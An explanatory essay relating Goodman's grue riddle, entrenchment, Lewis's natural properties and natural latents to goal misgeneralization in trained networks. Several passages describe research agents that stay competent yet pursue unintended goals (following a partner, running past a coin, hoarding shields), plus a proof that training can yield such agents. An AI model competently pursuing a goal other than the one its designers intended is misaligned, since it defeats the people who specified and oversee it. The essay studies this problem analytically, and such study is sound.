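# Goodman's new riddle of induction and the goals a network learns from finite data

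## Grue, and the same gap in trained goals

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) first posed the new riddle of induction in a short note of 1946 and developed it in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Goodman showed that any finite set of observations fits many generalizations that contradict one another about the next case, and that logic alone cannot determine which of them the observations support.

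Engineers who train neural networks face a similar problem. A network learns from a finite set of examples, and many rules of behaviour fit those examples equally well but differ on other inputs. When the rule amounts to a goal, two systems with the same training record may pursue different goals outside the training setting.

### Copper and third sons

If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that lends some support to the claim that all copper does. But if one man in a room is a third son, nobody would treat that as support for the claim that every man in the room is a third son. Both inferences have the same grammatical form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* (2014) points out, so the form cannot explain the difference.

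Philosophers call the copper generalization lawlike. Its instances confirm it, and it supports claims about what would have happened, such as that this spoon would conduct if it were copper. The claim about the room is at best true by accident, and it gives no reason to think another visitor would have been a third son. Goodman wanted a criterion that separates lawlike generalizations from accidental ones, and he invented the word "grue" to show how hard one is to find.

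### Grue and bleen

Fix some future time t. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Together the two words cover the same ground as "green" and "blue":

| | Green things | Blue things |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before t | grue | bleen |
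| Not examined before t | bleen | grue |

A gemologist has examined many emeralds before time t and found every one of them green. Each is also grue, since it is green and she examined it before t. If these observations support "all emeralds are green", they support "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree, because the evidence is the same. But the two hypotheses conflict over the first emerald that anyone examines after t. It will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue, because a grue stone that nobody examined before t is blue. Anyone can create as many other rival hypotheses as they like, with the same evidence behind them, by replacing blue with red or yellow or by choosing another t.

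The definition does not require any stone to change colour. If an emerald dug up after t is blue, it may have been blue all along.

Goodman (1946) first posed the puzzle with marbles. In *A Query on Confirmation*, he imagined drawing one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days up to VE day, every one of them red. The draws fit both "red" and "drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and not red", but the two descriptions disagree about the next marble. He then removed the date. A predicate that applies to a marble that is red and is not the hundredth, or that is not red and is the hundredth, creates the same conflict without mentioning order in time. The construction needs only some respect in which every observed case differs from the next one, and there is always such a respect.

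The same note contains a less famous example, which shows that the degree of confirmation can depend on how the evidence is described. A machine tosses out one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, how strongly should an observer expect two non-red balls and then a red one? If the observer describes the evidence toss by toss, the theory of confirmation that Goodman was examining multiplies the frequencies (two thirds, two thirds and one third) to get 4/27, which is far too low. If the observer instead describes it as thirty-two groups of three, each with the pattern non-red, non-red, red, the same theory gives the prediction a confirmation of 1. Goodman objected to a rule of always including the whole pattern in the description. If the ninety-six colours had come in a wholly irregular order, he argued, the rule would give full confirmation to the hypothesis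 that the next ninety-six would repeat that order exactly.

### Why the mention of a time does not settle it

Most people's first reaction is that grue is a cheat, because its definition mentions a date and the meaning of "green" does not. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated this objection more carefully in 1947. He distinguished positional predicates, which refer to particular times or places, from purely qualitative ones, which do not. He proposed that only purely qualitative predicates are safely *projectible*, meaning that observed cases support extending them to unobserved ones.

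Goodman replied by reversing the definitions, taking "grue" and "bleen" as the basic words. A thing is then green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. A thing is blue if it is bleen and someone examines it before t, or if it is grue and nobody does. Both definitions follow from the table above. In this language, the definition of "green" mentions a date, while "grue" is basic. Swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns each pair of definitions into the other. Any rule that depends only on the form of a predicate will therefore favour green in one language and grue in the other, so we need some further reason to start from English.

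Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, attributes all of the riddle's originality to this symmetry. People already knew by 1946 that a pattern can continue in many ways. The symmetry adds an argument that no account of induction can ever choose between the continuations, because any merit the account finds in green has a counterpart in grue. For example, if an account favors green because two green stones are "the same" in a way that two grue stones, one green and one blue, are not, a speaker of the other language can define a matching notion of sameness that fits the grue stones but not the green ones.

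Norton thinks the symmetry proves less than this. In physics, when two descriptions match sentence for sentence, they usually describe the same facts in different notation, like two coordinate systems laid over one space. If someone translated the whole of science into grue terms, the two versions would probably differ only in notation, and there would be nothing to choose between. If the translation covers only emeralds and their colours, facts outside it still distinguish green from grue, and an account of induction may use them. On his view, the riddle defeats only accounts that cannot use such facts, above all the bare rule that "some As are B" confirms "all As are B" for any A and B. This seems right, but someone still has to name the facts that favour green over grue and explain why they should count.

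In *Goodman's New Riddle of Induction Explained in Words of One Syllable*, Neth gives a useful test for any such explanation. He imagines people who are as used to grue as others are to green. A reason for projecting green fails the test if these people could use it, word for word, as a reason for projecting grue.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. Arguing that induction will work in future because it has worked so far is circular, since that argument is itself inductive. Hume concluded that people make these inferences out of habit.

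Goodman thought that Hume was basically right and that demanding a deeper justification for induction was a mistake, since deduction has none either. People accept a rule of logic because it agrees with the inferences they find valid, accept an inference because it agrees with the rules, and adjust both until they fit together. John Rawls later named this procedure reflective equilibrium. On this view, the remaining task is to state the rules that good inductions follow.

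Habit does not explain why people expect emeralds to go on being green rather than grue, since a long run of green emeralds is also a long run of grue emeralds. Solving Hume's problem by guaranteeing that the future will resemble the past would not solve the riddle either, because the future would resemble the past whether emeralds went on being green or went on being grue. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have projected it, or predicates true of the same things, far more often.

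### Training, loss and learned goals

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image, and computes an output, such as a label or a movement. The *training loss* measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the wanted ones, and training changes the weights little by little to lower it. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent in some environment. The designers define a score called reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns more of it.

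*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem in trained networks that resembles Goodman's. Two settings of the weights may both score well on the training data but give different outputs on other data. Which one training produces depends on random effects, such as the starting values of the weights, and on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when the data don't distinguish them. The risk of misgeneralization is greater under *distribution shift*, when the inputs in use differ in kind from those in training.

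Their main example is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replace the bot with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steers skilfully around the obstacles, follows its new partner and loses reward at one sphere after another, although it can observe the reward it has just received. The designers had specified the reward correctly. The agent was only ever rewarded for visiting the spheres in the right order, but throughout training this required the same behaviour as following its partner.

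A *learned goal* is the outcome that a trained system's behaviour is competently directed toward, in new situations as well as old. *Goal misgeneralization* happens when a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes the mistaken goal as one that coincides with the true goal during training but differs from it in deployment. Plain incompetence is a different failure. When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, and they do not count this as a mistaken goal.

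The best-known agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ran past a coin to the end of a video-game level. To tell the two failures apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues compare two explanations of what a system does in the new setting. The first treats the system as an agent and averages, over many possible reward functions, how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were pursuing that reward. The second treats it as a mere device and averages the probability of the behaviour over fixed policies that pursue no goal. If the agent explanation makes the behaviour more probable but the intended reward is low, the system has misgeneralized its goal, and the observer can then work out which reward function it is probably pursuing.

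Shah and colleagues use a broader test that also applies outside reinforcement learning. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well with no further tuning. The system is capable of a task if a little tuning would be enough for it to perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting but performs some other task well instead. Neither test requires the system to represent its goal or have anything like a desire.

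Writers do not always apply the term so strictly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a case in a small grid world where the goal square and the lava never moved during training. The agent got stuck when they were moved to new positions. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, this could just as well be a loss of skill.

### The gap as a formula

The simplest exact statement of the gap comes from Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, who went on to study how several kinds of network fill it. Let an input x be a list of values, each either +1 or −1, and let f be the function that the designers want the network to learn. Suppose that one entry, xᵢ, equals +1 in every training example. Now consider

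f(x) + (1 − xᵢ)Δ(x)

where Δ is any function at all. On every training example 1 − xᵢ is zero, the second term disappears, and the output is f(x). Where xᵢ is −1, the output is f(x) + 2Δ(x), which can take any value whatever. All these functions are *interpolators*: they match the training data exactly, so they all have the same training loss. The inputs with xᵢ = −1 make up the *unseen region*, where the interpolators are free to disagree.

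With ten entries, one of which never varies in training, 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs lie in the unseen region. Even a network that can answer only yes or no could answer those inputs in 2^512 different ways. The gap can also arise without a frozen entry. Suppose a network learns the majority vote of three people, and the first two never both vote no in the training data. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero on all the data and can replace the 1 − xᵢ used above.

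Grue is one choice of Δ. Let c be +1 for a green stone and −1 for a blue one, and let t be +1 if someone examined the stone before the chosen date and −1 if nobody did. A network learns to accept green stones and reject blue ones, and its training data contain only stones examined before the date, so t is always +1. The wanted function is f = c. Now set Δ = −c:

c − (1 − t)c = tc

The product tc is +1 for green stones examined before the date and for blue stones not examined before it, and −1 for all others. This is the rule "accept what is grue". If we call this product g, then c = tg, because t times t is always 1. The two languages are therefore symmetric, since green can be defined from grue and t in the same way that grue is defined from green and t.

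The network's situation closely resembles Goodman's story, except that his gemologist does not know the colour of the next stone. The network is given both colour and date, and the open question is which of them its answer will depend on. This version is more relevant to trained goals. The sphere agent could observe both its partner's path and its own reward, and the question was which of them would determine its behaviour.

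Most choices of Δ do not produce a goal, since a system whose outputs in the unseen region are arbitrary would flounder there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers the cases where the system remains competent. Suppose two goals have exactly the same optimal policies in every training environment, but in some environment outside training, every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. An agent that pursues the second goal competently everywhere will also behave optimally for the first goal in training. A procedure that may return any capable agent that does well in training may therefore return this one, which will competently do the wrong thing in the environment outside training. The proof shows that this outcome is possible but does not estimate how often training produces it, and a real training procedure does not pick at random among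 the agents that pass.

In practice, the two goals need not match perfectly in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where monsters chased it and shields gave protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. The training data were enough to tell the goals apart, since apples had earned reward and shields never had, but putting shields first worked well enough during training. Goal misgeneralization is therefore broader than grue, because it includes cases where the evidence distinguishes the goals slightly but training does not use that difference enough to produce the intended goal.

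### Three questions about one network

Three questions about a network in this position are easy to confuse, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

Goodman's argument doesn't leave open what the finished network will do. Once training stops, the weights fix the output for every possible input, including those in the unseen region, or the probabilities of different outputs if the designers build in some randomness. Anyone who can construct an input from that region can run the network on it and observe the result. When researchers changed the sphere agent's partner, they learned that the agent had been following it. The difficulty is practical, because the unseen region is usually enormous and nobody knows beforehand which part of it will matter.

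Which network training selects is a question of cause and effect. When all the candidates have the same training loss, the loss cannot determine which one is selected, so the selection must depend on the architecture, the training procedure, the features in which the network encodes its inputs, or the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. A researcher can settle this for a given setup by training many networks on the same data and counting how many end up with each goal.

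Goodman asked whether a generalization is warranted, and counting the networks that learn it can't answer that. If every network ever trained projected grue, we would learn something about networks but still not know the colour of the next emerald. A belief about emeralds is warranted if the evidence supports it, and the next emerald will at least show which prediction was true. A learned goal is judged by whether it is what the designers intended. The sphere agent's losses count as errors because its designers chose to reward the right order. A designer who wanted a faithful follower could have called the same behaviour a success.

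## The view that past use decides

Goodman's own answer to the riddle was entrenchment, the idea that people are entitled to go on projecting "green" because they have projected it so often before. This answer is more careful than its reputation suggests. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, remarks that philosophers have perhaps taken it less seriously than any other solution, and have seldom given much argument for dismissing it.

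### The rules of projection

Goodman's rules apply to hypotheses of the form "all As are B". Four terms describe how such a hypothesis stands.

- It is *supported* if some examined A is B.
- It is *violated* if some examined A is not B.
- It is *exhausted* if the evidence already covers every A, so that nothing remains to predict.
- It is *overridden* if it conflicts with a hypothesis that fits the evidence equally well and has better entrenched predicates.

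Dorst explains that one hypothesis overrides another only if one of its two predicates is much better entrenched than the rival's corresponding predicate, and the other is at least as well entrenched as its counterpart.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three classes of hypothesis. A hypothesis is *projectible* if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. It is *unprojectible* if it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden. It is *nonprojectible* if it and some conflicting hypothesis are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and neither is overridden.

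On the day before t, the gemologist's green emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". No emerald she has examined violates either hypothesis, and neither is exhausted, because some emeralds are still in the ground. The two conflict over the first emerald that anyone examines after t. Both begin with "emerald", so the choice between them depends on "green" and "grue". People have made predictions about green things for thousands of years and almost none about grue things, so the grue hypothesis is overridden and therefore unprojectible. The rivals that put red or yellow in place of blue, or choose another t, are overridden for the same reason. With all these rivals eliminated, "all emeralds are green" is projectible.

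Entrenchment only decides between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. If the first emerald examined after t turns out to be blue, "all emeralds are green" is false, however often people have used "green" in past predictions.

The third verdict covers ties that entrenchment cannot break. Suppose every cube examined so far is wooden and red, and every metal thing examined so far is a blue ball. "All cubes are red" and "all metal things are blue" then conflict over the colour of the first metal cube. All four predicates are familiar, so neither hypothesis overrides the other, and Goodman's rules make no prediction about the cube's colour.

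### Classes and inherited entrenchment

For Goodman, the class of things a predicate picks out becomes entrenched. Every projection of a coextensive predicate, one true of exactly the same things, therefore adds to the same record of past use. Otherwise a gemologist who switched from English to Spanish would have to build a new record for "verde", and the same emeralds would give a prediction less support in Spanish than in English. The record for "green" does not count toward "grue", because the two words pick out different classes.

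A new predicate may not be coextensive with any predicate that people have already used in predictions. Goodman lets it inherit entrenchment from a "parent predicate", which applies to the class of things the new predicate covers, taken as a whole. Even if nobody has ever made a prediction about the marbles in bag B, people have made many about bagfuls of marbles, and the marbles in bag B are a bagful. "Marble in bag B" therefore inherits some entrenchment, which can decide between hypotheses when the past use of their own predicates does not.

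### Why Goodman stops at habit

Goodman looks for no deeper justification because he thinks people can justify rules and inferences only by adjusting them to each other. When an inference that seems valid breaks a rule, the choice between them depends on which one people trust more and on whether the amended rules would remain consistent, simple enough to apply and useful for drawing conclusions.

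Goodman held that people judge "green" to be projectible because they have habitually projected it, and that "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones". This reverses the usual order of explanation, in which people project "green" because they see that it is projectible.

Goodman also argued that rival criteria tacitly depend on habit. In 1960 the philosophers Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein proposed that one can paint green with a single pigment, while grue needs two, green for the time before t and blue for the time after. Goodman replied that black and white cross-hatching could stand for grue in a single picture. Barker and Achinstein could exclude cross-hatching only by insisting on the customary ways of depicting colour, so their criterion would also depend on custom.

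Dorst shows that the reply also applies to a test for hypotheses that Frank Jackson suggested in 1975, which asks whether the examined things would still have had the feature if nobody had examined them before t. The emeralds would still have been green but not grue. Philosophers usually evaluate such claims by asking what is true in the most similar possible situation, and speakers of the grue language could judge similarity differently. Jackson must therefore rely on the customary notion of similarity. The reply fails only against entrenchment, since anyone who insists on the customary meaning of "entrenched" is still appealing to entrenchment.

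The argument is clever but proves too much. Dorst imagines someone who writes down a list of all the projectible predicates. The list separates them perfectly from the others, yet Goodman seems obliged to call it only an indirect appeal to custom, because its words need their customary meanings. By that standard, custom would also decide what a speed limit forbids. The words on the sign do get their meaning from custom, but what the sign forbids also depends on the number on it.

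### New terms, and practice without warrant

Goodman's rules favour old predicates, but they still let science advance by introducing new ones, as it often does. A new predicate is at a disadvantage only when its hypothesis conflicts with a better entrenched one that fits the evidence equally well, and a single counterexample rules out the older hypothesis. Dorst traces Goodman's attitude to his teacher C. I. Lewis, who held that people give up concepts that fail and replace them with corrected ones.

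An eighteenth-century naturalist might have examined cod and cows but never a whale, at a time when "mammal" was a new term and many people still counted whales as fish. The hypotheses "all fish breathe through gills" and "all mammals breathe with lungs" would conflict over whales, and "fish" is much the older word. But "animal that suckles its young" applies to the same animals as "mammal", so any past predictions about such animals also count in favour of "mammal". If there were enough of these predictions, the rules would leave the question open until someone dissected a whale. If there were few, the naturalist should expect gills under the rules, even if she had excellent anatomical reasons to expect lungs. The only exception would be if she could turn those reasons into another hypothesis with better entrenched predicates. So the objection has some force, but only while the evidence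 supports both hypotheses equally.

A more common complaint is that Goodman describes what people do without saying why they are right to do it. Dorst distinguishes two tasks, telling good inductions from bad ones and justifying the good ones. Goodman would reject the distinction, because he thinks an accurate account of accepted practice is the justification.

But entrenchment fails Neth's test, since a community that had always used "grue" could point to its own long history of projecting it. Goodman can accept this and say that "grue" would be projectible for them. That community and ours would then be equally entitled to their predictions, although at least one would be wrong about the next emerald. This answer doesn't help someone who wants to know what to expect from emeralds, not just what her neighbours would expect.

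Dorst also applies the riddle to Goodman's own rule. Call a hypothesis *protoprojectible* at a given time if it is projectible and the time is before t, or if it is unprojectible and the time is after t. Everything up to now that fits "well entrenched hypotheses are projectible" also fits "well entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible". Preferring the first because "projectible" is better entrenched would assume the rule in order to defend it. Dorst does not consider this fatal, and it isn't fatal for Goodman, who never promised to guarantee induction.

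### Plus and quus

The hardest objection comes from a puzzle about meaning that the philosopher Saul Kripke set out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presented it as an argument that had struck him when reading Ludwig Wittgenstein. He endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he also drew from Wittgenstein (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*).

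Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function with this definition:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

So 20 quus 30 is 50 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as with addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic says she should answer 5 if she wants to go on using the word as she always has, and asks what fact about her past shows that she meant plus.

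She might reply that she was following a method for adding two numbers, which was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" she meant *quount*, which is to count in the ordinary way unless the heap was made by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. Any further rule she offers will also consist of words she has applied to only finitely many cases. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, notes that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions.

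*On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) separates two questions about "grue". Goodman asks why we should not predict that grass, which has been grue so far, will stay grue. Kripke asks how a speaker knows that she did not mean grue by "green" all along. If she did, then after time t she should call the sky green and not the grass.

Dorst argues that Goodman cannot avoid Kripke's question in his own theory. Entrenchment is a count of how often people have projected a class, so counting requires knowing which class they meant. Pointing to examples won't settle this, because every green thing that parents showed a child before t was also grue. A verbal description won't settle it either, because the same question arises about the words in the description. Speakers have agreed so far about what to call green, but inferring that they will continue to agree is an induction of the kind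 in dispute.

Goodman rejected the idea that human minds are alike and naturally settle on the same classes. He argued that if minds are drawn to some classes over others, those classes must share some feature, and that feature would be the real criterion. He preferred to say that the first choices were "chance choices sanctified by habit". A speaker cannot appeal to her own past use either. If nothing distinguishes green from grue except how often she has used each, nothing determines which one she was using.

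Goodman could reply that every inquiry has to take something for granted, and that what people mean by "green" is clear enough to start from. Dorst answers that the same arguments support both the doubt about which classes matter in nature and the doubt about which classes people's words pick out, so it is arbitrary to dismiss one doubt and keep the other.

Kripke's own response, the sceptical solution, is to stop looking for a fact about the individual speaker that determines what she means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, members of a community may say that someone means green by "green" if they observe, in enough cases, that her use agrees with theirs. Goodman could then count her projections as projections of green. But before t, her use agrees equally well with that of a community that means grue, so he could do this only because the community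 habitually describes itself as meaning green.

The objection shows that if nothing besides past use distinguishes green from grue, then past use doesn't distinguish them either. Dorst leaves open whether to accept this sceptical result or reject the assumptions that led to it. Rejecting the assumptions seems more reasonable, because nobody could state the riddle without meaning green by "green", so accepting the result would undermine the riddle along with the solution. But if we reject them, something besides past use, in the world or in the speakers, must help fix what "green" picks out. Entrenchment therefore cannot be the whole answer, though it can still serve as a record of which classes people have found worth projecting.

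### What a network could inherit from text

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word in a large body of text, most of it written by people. Goodman did not discuss such systems, so what follows is an inference from his rules. The text records human projection. Gardeners, chemists and people who write field guides make predictions about green things, while "grue" appears mostly in philosophy, where people discuss it without predicting that anything will be grue.

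A network trained on human text could learn how often people use each predicate, but frequency is a poor guide by itself. Folk tales often mention third sons, yet people don't use that predicate to predict anything about the next man to enter a room. It would be more informative for the network to learn which words people use in forecasts and general laws, and which words can replace one another. Interchangeable words would roughly match the coextensive predicates that Goodman counts when judging how entrenched a predicate is. The network could not calculate an exact score for entrenchment because, as Goodman admitted, the line between projecting a predicate and merely using it is inexact.

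Text does not supply the classes themselves. People wrote all of it before some cut-off date, and if t is that date, everything they had examined and correctly called green was also grue. A child learning English is in the same position, so this alone does not make the network worse off than a person. But if the child learns to mean green rather than grue because she sorts things as other people do, the network may not share that way of sorting.

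For Goodman, a network that predicts that emeralds will be green has all the justification a prediction can have, because it agrees with established practice. This is probably the most favourable case for his view. But it requires the network to follow the record of past use as well as contain it, and no step in ordinary training compares how entrenched rival hypotheses are. Whether features learned from text guide what a network learns later has to be tested by experiment.

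Entrenchment cannot decide between some goals, and better training on text would not change this. It would count against a goal such as "reach the coin until the end of 2027 and avoid it afterwards". But the agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level had been trained on runs that fitted both "every successful run reaches the coin" and "every successful run reaches the end of the level", and both consist of familiar predicates. The same is true of visiting spheres in the right order and following a partner. Goodman's rules class such pairs as nonprojectible, like the predictions about the metal cube. People have long written about both going after coins and getting to the end of things, and nothing in that record favours one goal over the other.

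## The view that the world's own kinds decide

Perhaps people have projected "green" for so long because green things really are alike. On this view, a predicate is projectible if it marks a real division in the world, and its long record of use only shows that people noticed the division. Copper is a real kind, so the way one piece behaves is a guide to how other pieces behave. The third sons in a room have nothing in common that would make the next visitor a third son. Grue things are a mixed collection of green and blue things, grouped together by Goodman's definition.

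If this is right, divisions in the world could help fix what people mean by "green", which past use alone could not do. It would also mean that a community was mistaken to project "grue", even if it had always done so.

### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis gave the most influential account of such divisions in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He starts from the view that for any set of actual or possible things, there is a property that a thing has simply by belonging to the set (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*). Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing like each other. Such properties can't explain why two emeralds are more alike than an emerald and a sapphire.

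Lewis calls a small minority of properties *natural*. Things that share a natural property resemble one another because of it, and these properties help determine what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Having unit electric charge is highly natural, being metallic is somewhat less natural, and being grue is hardly natural at all.

Lewis leaves open what makes a property natural. Things that share a natural property may have a *universal* in common, an entity that is wholly present in each of them. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted only the universals needed to explain how things resemble and affect one another. Lewis lists "grue", "owned by Fred" and "golden or wooden" among the candidates that Armstrong's theory excludes. Alternatively, it may be a basic fact that some classes of things are natural and others are not.

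Green is not perfectly natural either, since Lewis doubts that there are universals for the colours. But green only has to be more natural than grue, and it seems to be. Any two green things are alike in colour, while one grue thing may be green and another blue.

Goodman's reversal of the definitions doesn't weaken this view. A speaker's choice of basic words doesn't make a green stone resemble a blue one, and if she defines "similar" so that all grue things count as similar, she is talking about something other than resemblance. As in Neth's test, she could repeat word for word the advice to project natural properties, but if she meant what Lewis means by "natural", she would be wrong to call grue natural.

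Lewis never claimed to have solved the riddle this way. *Naturalness and Projectibility*, a short note on the omission, notes that the philosopher Anthony Quinton had listed the riddle among the uses of natural classes. It suggests that Lewis may have thought the solution too obvious to mention, or thought it failed. It could fail because in some possible worlds only predicates like "grue" give true predictions. In one such world, every mine yields green emeralds until time t and blue ones afterwards, so anyone who projects the natural property, green, gets every later emerald wrong.

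So we can use natural properties to say what it would be for emeralds to go on as before, but not to show that they will. Olson argues in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts* that the new riddle then reduces to Hume's old problem. That would be progress, because Goodman's challenge was that nobody could say what going on as before is.

### Laws and the contents of thought

Lewis did use natural properties for two related tasks, one of which was to say what a law of nature is. On his account, the laws are the regularities in whichever true system of statements best combines simplicity with information. But a suitable choice of words can make any system look simple. Let F be a predicate true of all and only the things in worlds where the system holds. The whole system can then be stated as one axiom, "everything is F". Lewis rules this out by requiring the basic words to stand for perfectly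 natural properties. Not everyone thinks such accounts need them. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* examines versions of Lewis's theory of laws that do without perfectly natural properties and proposes similar changes to his other theories.

The other task was to say what people believe and want. Lewis showed that a bizarre interpretation of a person can fit her evidence and behaviour as well as a sensible one. If we take a group of possible worlds that are alike in everything she would observe and do, and exchange the probabilities and desirabilities that the sensible interpretation gives them, her behaviour remains just as rational, because it depends only on each group's total probability and average desirability. Yet she may now count as expecting horrible things everywhere she isn't looking, or as wanting them.

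Lewis concluded that interpretations must also be charitable, and that charity favours natural properties. We should take someone to believe that emeralds are green rather than grue. We should take her to want a long life whatever day she was born, rather than a long life if she wasn't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if she was. Lewis gave the same answer to Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus. He called quus "worse by a disjunction", so she meant plus unless she did something to show that she meant quus.

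Lewis insisted that this preference is part of what it is to have a belief or desire, not a discovery about human psychology. It therefore gives no reason to expect a network to generalize as its designers hope. If a network would accept green stones before t and blue ones afterwards, that behaviour is evidence against the description "it looks for green stones". We use charity only to choose between descriptions that fit equally well with everything the network would do.

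### How anyone could tell which properties are natural

Even if the world has natural divisions, someone still has to find out which predicates match them, and the gemologist has only the stones she examined before t. A linguist can study how people use a word, and a psychologist can study which things people find similar. But the divisions in the world itself are "beyond our immediate access" (Hatef, 2024, *Projectibility and Science*).

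Most philosophers who hold this view leave it to scientists to find out which properties are natural. Lewis's example is the discovery that neutrinos are not all alike. Physicists already knew that different neutrinos belong to different classes, since any two things do. They were surprised to learn that a natural property distinguishes some neutrinos from others. Lewis thought that scientists discover natural properties and laws together. Physicists believe in quark colour, for instance, because they could not find a satisfactory system of laws without it.

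But scientists reason inductively, so they seem to need projectible predicates before they can begin. Hatef considers a reply based on the small samples scientists often use. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron on a fairly small number of oil drops and generalized to all electrons. Erwin Chargaff studied nine types of organism and stated a rule about the composition of all DNA. Hilary Kornblith argued that such inferences are perfectly reliable when the population is uniform in the relevant respect, as copper is in conducting electricity. Hatef objects that this reply is still circular, because it assumes that the scientist is already dealing with a natural kind.

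Hatef's own defence of trusting scientific kinds relies on philosophical arguments for scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe what is really there. Scientists' interests influence which kinds they propose, but whether quarks exist and what they do doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Money, by contrast, exists only as long as people treat it as money. Hatef also notes that atoms and genes were theoretical ideas before better instruments made them observable.

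He admits that this defence works only if the argument for realism is not itself inductive. The usual argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. The riddle seems to arise again for this argument. A rival science with "grue" in place of "green" would have had the same successes up to now, because the two sciences agree about everything examined before t. Past success therefore can't show which science has the right kinds.

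A realist can still argue that anyone who predicts grue emeralds must also revise much of chemistry and optics. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb some colours of light and let others through. A blue emerald would need a different composition, or light and matter would have to behave differently. This gives anyone who accepts chemistry and optics good reason to expect green emeralds, but it won't persuade someone who also doubts that the predicates of those sciences are projectible.

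Olson answers the question of access differently, arguing that people can see how things are alike before they apply any concept to them. A gemologist can hold an emerald beside a sapphire and see that they differ in colour. She knows that a grue stone unexamined before t would look like the sapphire, so grue stones need not resemble one another. The argument is attractive for colours, shapes and sizes, on which Olson concentrates. But it relies on the observer's sense of similarity, which Quine attributed to evolution. A network has a different history, and the argument does not show that it groups its inputs as people do.

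### Natural latents

A mathematical version of the view, from AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), starts from this worry. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned to make the same predictions about the same observations. Alice might be a person and Bob an AI system. Each explains the observations with *latents*, variables in the agent's model that it does not directly observe, and the two may use quite different ones. Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions Alice can be sure that one of her latents can be translated into Bob's terms.

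A latent Λ is a *natural latent* over two parts of what they observe, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once an agent knows Λ, learning one part tells it nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: each part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose that all the stones in a mine have the same colour, and that a mine is equally likely to be green or blue. Each stone is also heavy or light, independently of its colour and of the other stones. X₁ is the colour and weight of one stone from the mine, and X₂ is the colour and weight of another. Here is how four candidates do:

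| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the mine | yes | yes |
| Colour of the mine and weight of the first stone | yes | no |
| Weight of the first stone | no | no |
| A constant, which carries no information | no | yes |

Only the colour of the mine meets both conditions. The constant fails mediation because one stone's colour still reveals the other's after the constant is known. The colour combined with the first stone's weight fails redundancy because nobody can work out that weight from the second stone.

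Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that Bob might use, provided that they agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂ and that Bob's latent meets the mediation condition. Bob's latent must contain all the information that the two parts share, because otherwise the parts would not be independent given it. Alice's latent contains only shared information, since she can work it out from either part. Bob's latent therefore contains everything in hers. For example, if Bob keeps track of the mine's colour and the first stone's weight, Alice can recover the colour by ignoring the weight.

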